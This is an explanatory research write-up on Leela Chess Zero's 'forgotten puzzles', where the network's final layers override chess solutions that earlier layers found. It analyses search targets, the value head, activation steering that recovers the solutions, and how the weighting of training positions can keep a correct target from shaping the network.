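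Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings of the self-play run that generated the network's training data. Several of these settings make the search explore moves to which the network gives low probability. The program flattens the network's probabilities before using them, and it adds random noise at the root with a weight of 0.1. It also treats each unvisited root move as a certain win, so in practice every legal move gets at least one visit. The search stops when further visits barely change the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits on the forgotten puzzles.

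| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move's share of visits, mean | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Correct move has the most visits | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Probability of correct move after layer 13, median | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of correct move at output, median | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Policy loss after layer 13, mean | 1.716 | 1.026 |
| Policy loss at output, mean | 2.223 | 0.523 |

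The target was right in almost every forgotten puzzle. In a typical one, the push on the correct move (π − p) would have been about 0.93 − 0.16 = +0.77. The search also gave the correct move the highest value at the root in 99.5 percent of cases, so a longer search would have favoured it even more.

The penultimate layer's move probabilities were closer to the target than the output's in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only puzzles where the output was wrong and some earlier layer was right were selected. The visit counts are more informative, since the selection did not require the search to find the solution.

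The search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, or 0.6 percent. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most, the value head rated the position after the correct move as lost, and the search gave the move few visits. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy head would have learned the search's mistake.

Comparing the network's output, the recomputed target and the analysis of an independent engine such as Stockfish therefore shows whether the network would have learned an error from its search or makes it even though the search avoids it. The method also takes little compute, since all the search experiments ran in about half a day on one workstation. It requires the right search settings, which Leela's developers publish but many laboratories don't.

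The recomputed target may still differ from what the search would have produced during training, because it uses the finished network, whereas the training data came from searches by an earlier network that may have evaluated some sacrifices worse. The test also used only one draw of the random noise per puzzle. These objections matter less for the puzzles that end in immediate mate, nearly a quarter of the total, because the search scores checkmates by the rules and needs no value estimate for them. Running the same test with the earlier network would be a useful check on the longer and less forcing solutions.

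### The value head before and after the move

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head ranks first. In one of these puzzles, the solution is a rook sacrifice on g7, but the policy head ranks a king move first. The value head gives the player a 99.5 percent chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 91 percent chance of losing after the king move.

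In value play, the value head evaluates the position after the winning move has been made. When Sandmann and colleagues gave it the puzzle positions themselves, it missed the win, as the policy head had. Its average estimate was a 21.6 percent chance of winning, compared with 75.6 percent after the correct move and 63.0 percent for the starting positions of solved puzzles.

They also calculated the chance of winning by weighting the value head's estimate after each legal move by the policy head's probability for that move. This gave 23.0 percent, close to the direct estimate, and more than half of it came from the correct move. On average, then, the value head rates these positions roughly as if the raw policy were about to choose the move.

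That is surprising for a head trained on the searching agent's games. The searching agent would put about 93 percent of its visits on the correct move, after which the value head's own estimate of the chance of winning is about 76 percent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 70 percent chance of winning, more than three times the direct estimate. So the value head probably misses its own training target in these positions too. Confirming this would require playing the positions out.

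### What search corrects

After one visit, the rook sacrifice has a search value close to a certain win. Sandmann and colleagues measured how quickly the search finds such solutions with Leela's normal match settings, which include no noise. They compared the ordinary network with a version whose policy came from layer 13. The table shows how often each played the correct first move.

| Search size (nodes) | Forgotten, output policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
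|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With one node, the engine plays the raw policy's top move, so by definition it solves none of the forgotten puzzles. At 800 nodes it solves almost all of them, so the problem is hard to notice from the full engine's play alone. The last layer makes the search slower to find these solutions, but it slightly reduces the search needed on solved puzzles.

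### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers override the solution because the network has learned to prefer safe moves. To measure this, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which score features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move changed each feature, then averaged the changes, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

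They then tried to weaken these preferences by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations during a forward pass. They calculated the vector from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The best setting added the vector after layer 13 and reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved. The setting also recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose it. Random vectors helped far less.

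So the network usually retains enough of the solution for a crude change to recover it. It is less certain that the change works specifically by removing a preference for safety. In 98.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes such moves more likely will solve many of them. Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which suggests that it does more than undo a late override.

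The researchers examined this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate. Three of the four safety-related terms worked better than the correlation predicted, while the player's own king safety was only slightly above the prediction. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, and they don't claim to know how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network.

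### One position's target and the pressure of training

If the target in these positions was right, it may seem odd that training produced a network that gets them wrong. The reason is that training changes parameters shared by all positions. The policy term's average push on the parameters θ is

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [π(a|s) − p(a|s)] · ∂ℓ(a|s)/∂θ

where d(s) is how often position s occurs in the training data and ℓ(a|s) is the raw score of move a there. A large error in a rare position can count for less than small errors in many common ones.

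In a made-up example, a certain kind of sacrifice is possible in 50 positions. It wins in one, where the search gives it 93 percent of the visits, and fails in the other 49, where it gets 1 percent. If the late layers treat all 50 alike, the policy loss is smallest when the sacrifice has a probability of (0.93 + 49 × 0.01)/50, or about 2.8 percent. At that probability, the push from each position (the target minus the probability) is +0.90 in the winning position and −0.018 in each of the others. The 49 small pushes add up to −0.90 and cancel the large one, so training leaves the probability at 2.8 percent even though the target in the winning position is 93 percent.

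A network that could distinguish the winning case would have a lower loss, and the look-ahead results suggest that Leela's trunk often contains the information needed. But learning to use it in the last layer would reduce the loss only in the rare position, and any change that made predictions worse in the common ones would increase the loss by more. This fits the measurements of the last layer, which raises the loss on forgotten puzzles, halves it on solved ones and adds almost 600 Elo overall.

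Sandmann and colleagues conclude that forgotten puzzles are a failure of the network, not of its training objective. This is correct for the target at each position, but the full objective is an average weighted by d(s), and they think these positions most likely never occurred in training. If so, d(s) was zero and the target, though excellent, had no effect on the network. Everything the network does in these positions then carried over from other positions.

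The same algorithm can teach a network different things if the training positions change. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), AlphaZero misevaluated Penrose positions, chess puzzles composed to be hard for computers. A version that also played training games starting from the puzzles correctly evaluated them as draws. Its search values improved along with its raw policy and value outputs, so the original program's search had also misevaluated some of these positions. Unlike in Leela's forgotten puzzles, a target recomputed with the original program would have been a poor guide to the right answer.

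The link between safe play and the training distribution is still an inference for Leela. Researchers could test it by collecting self-play positions in which the last layer sharply lowers the probability of a sacrifice, then recomputing the training target for each position. If the explanation is right, the search should give most of those sacrifices very few visits.
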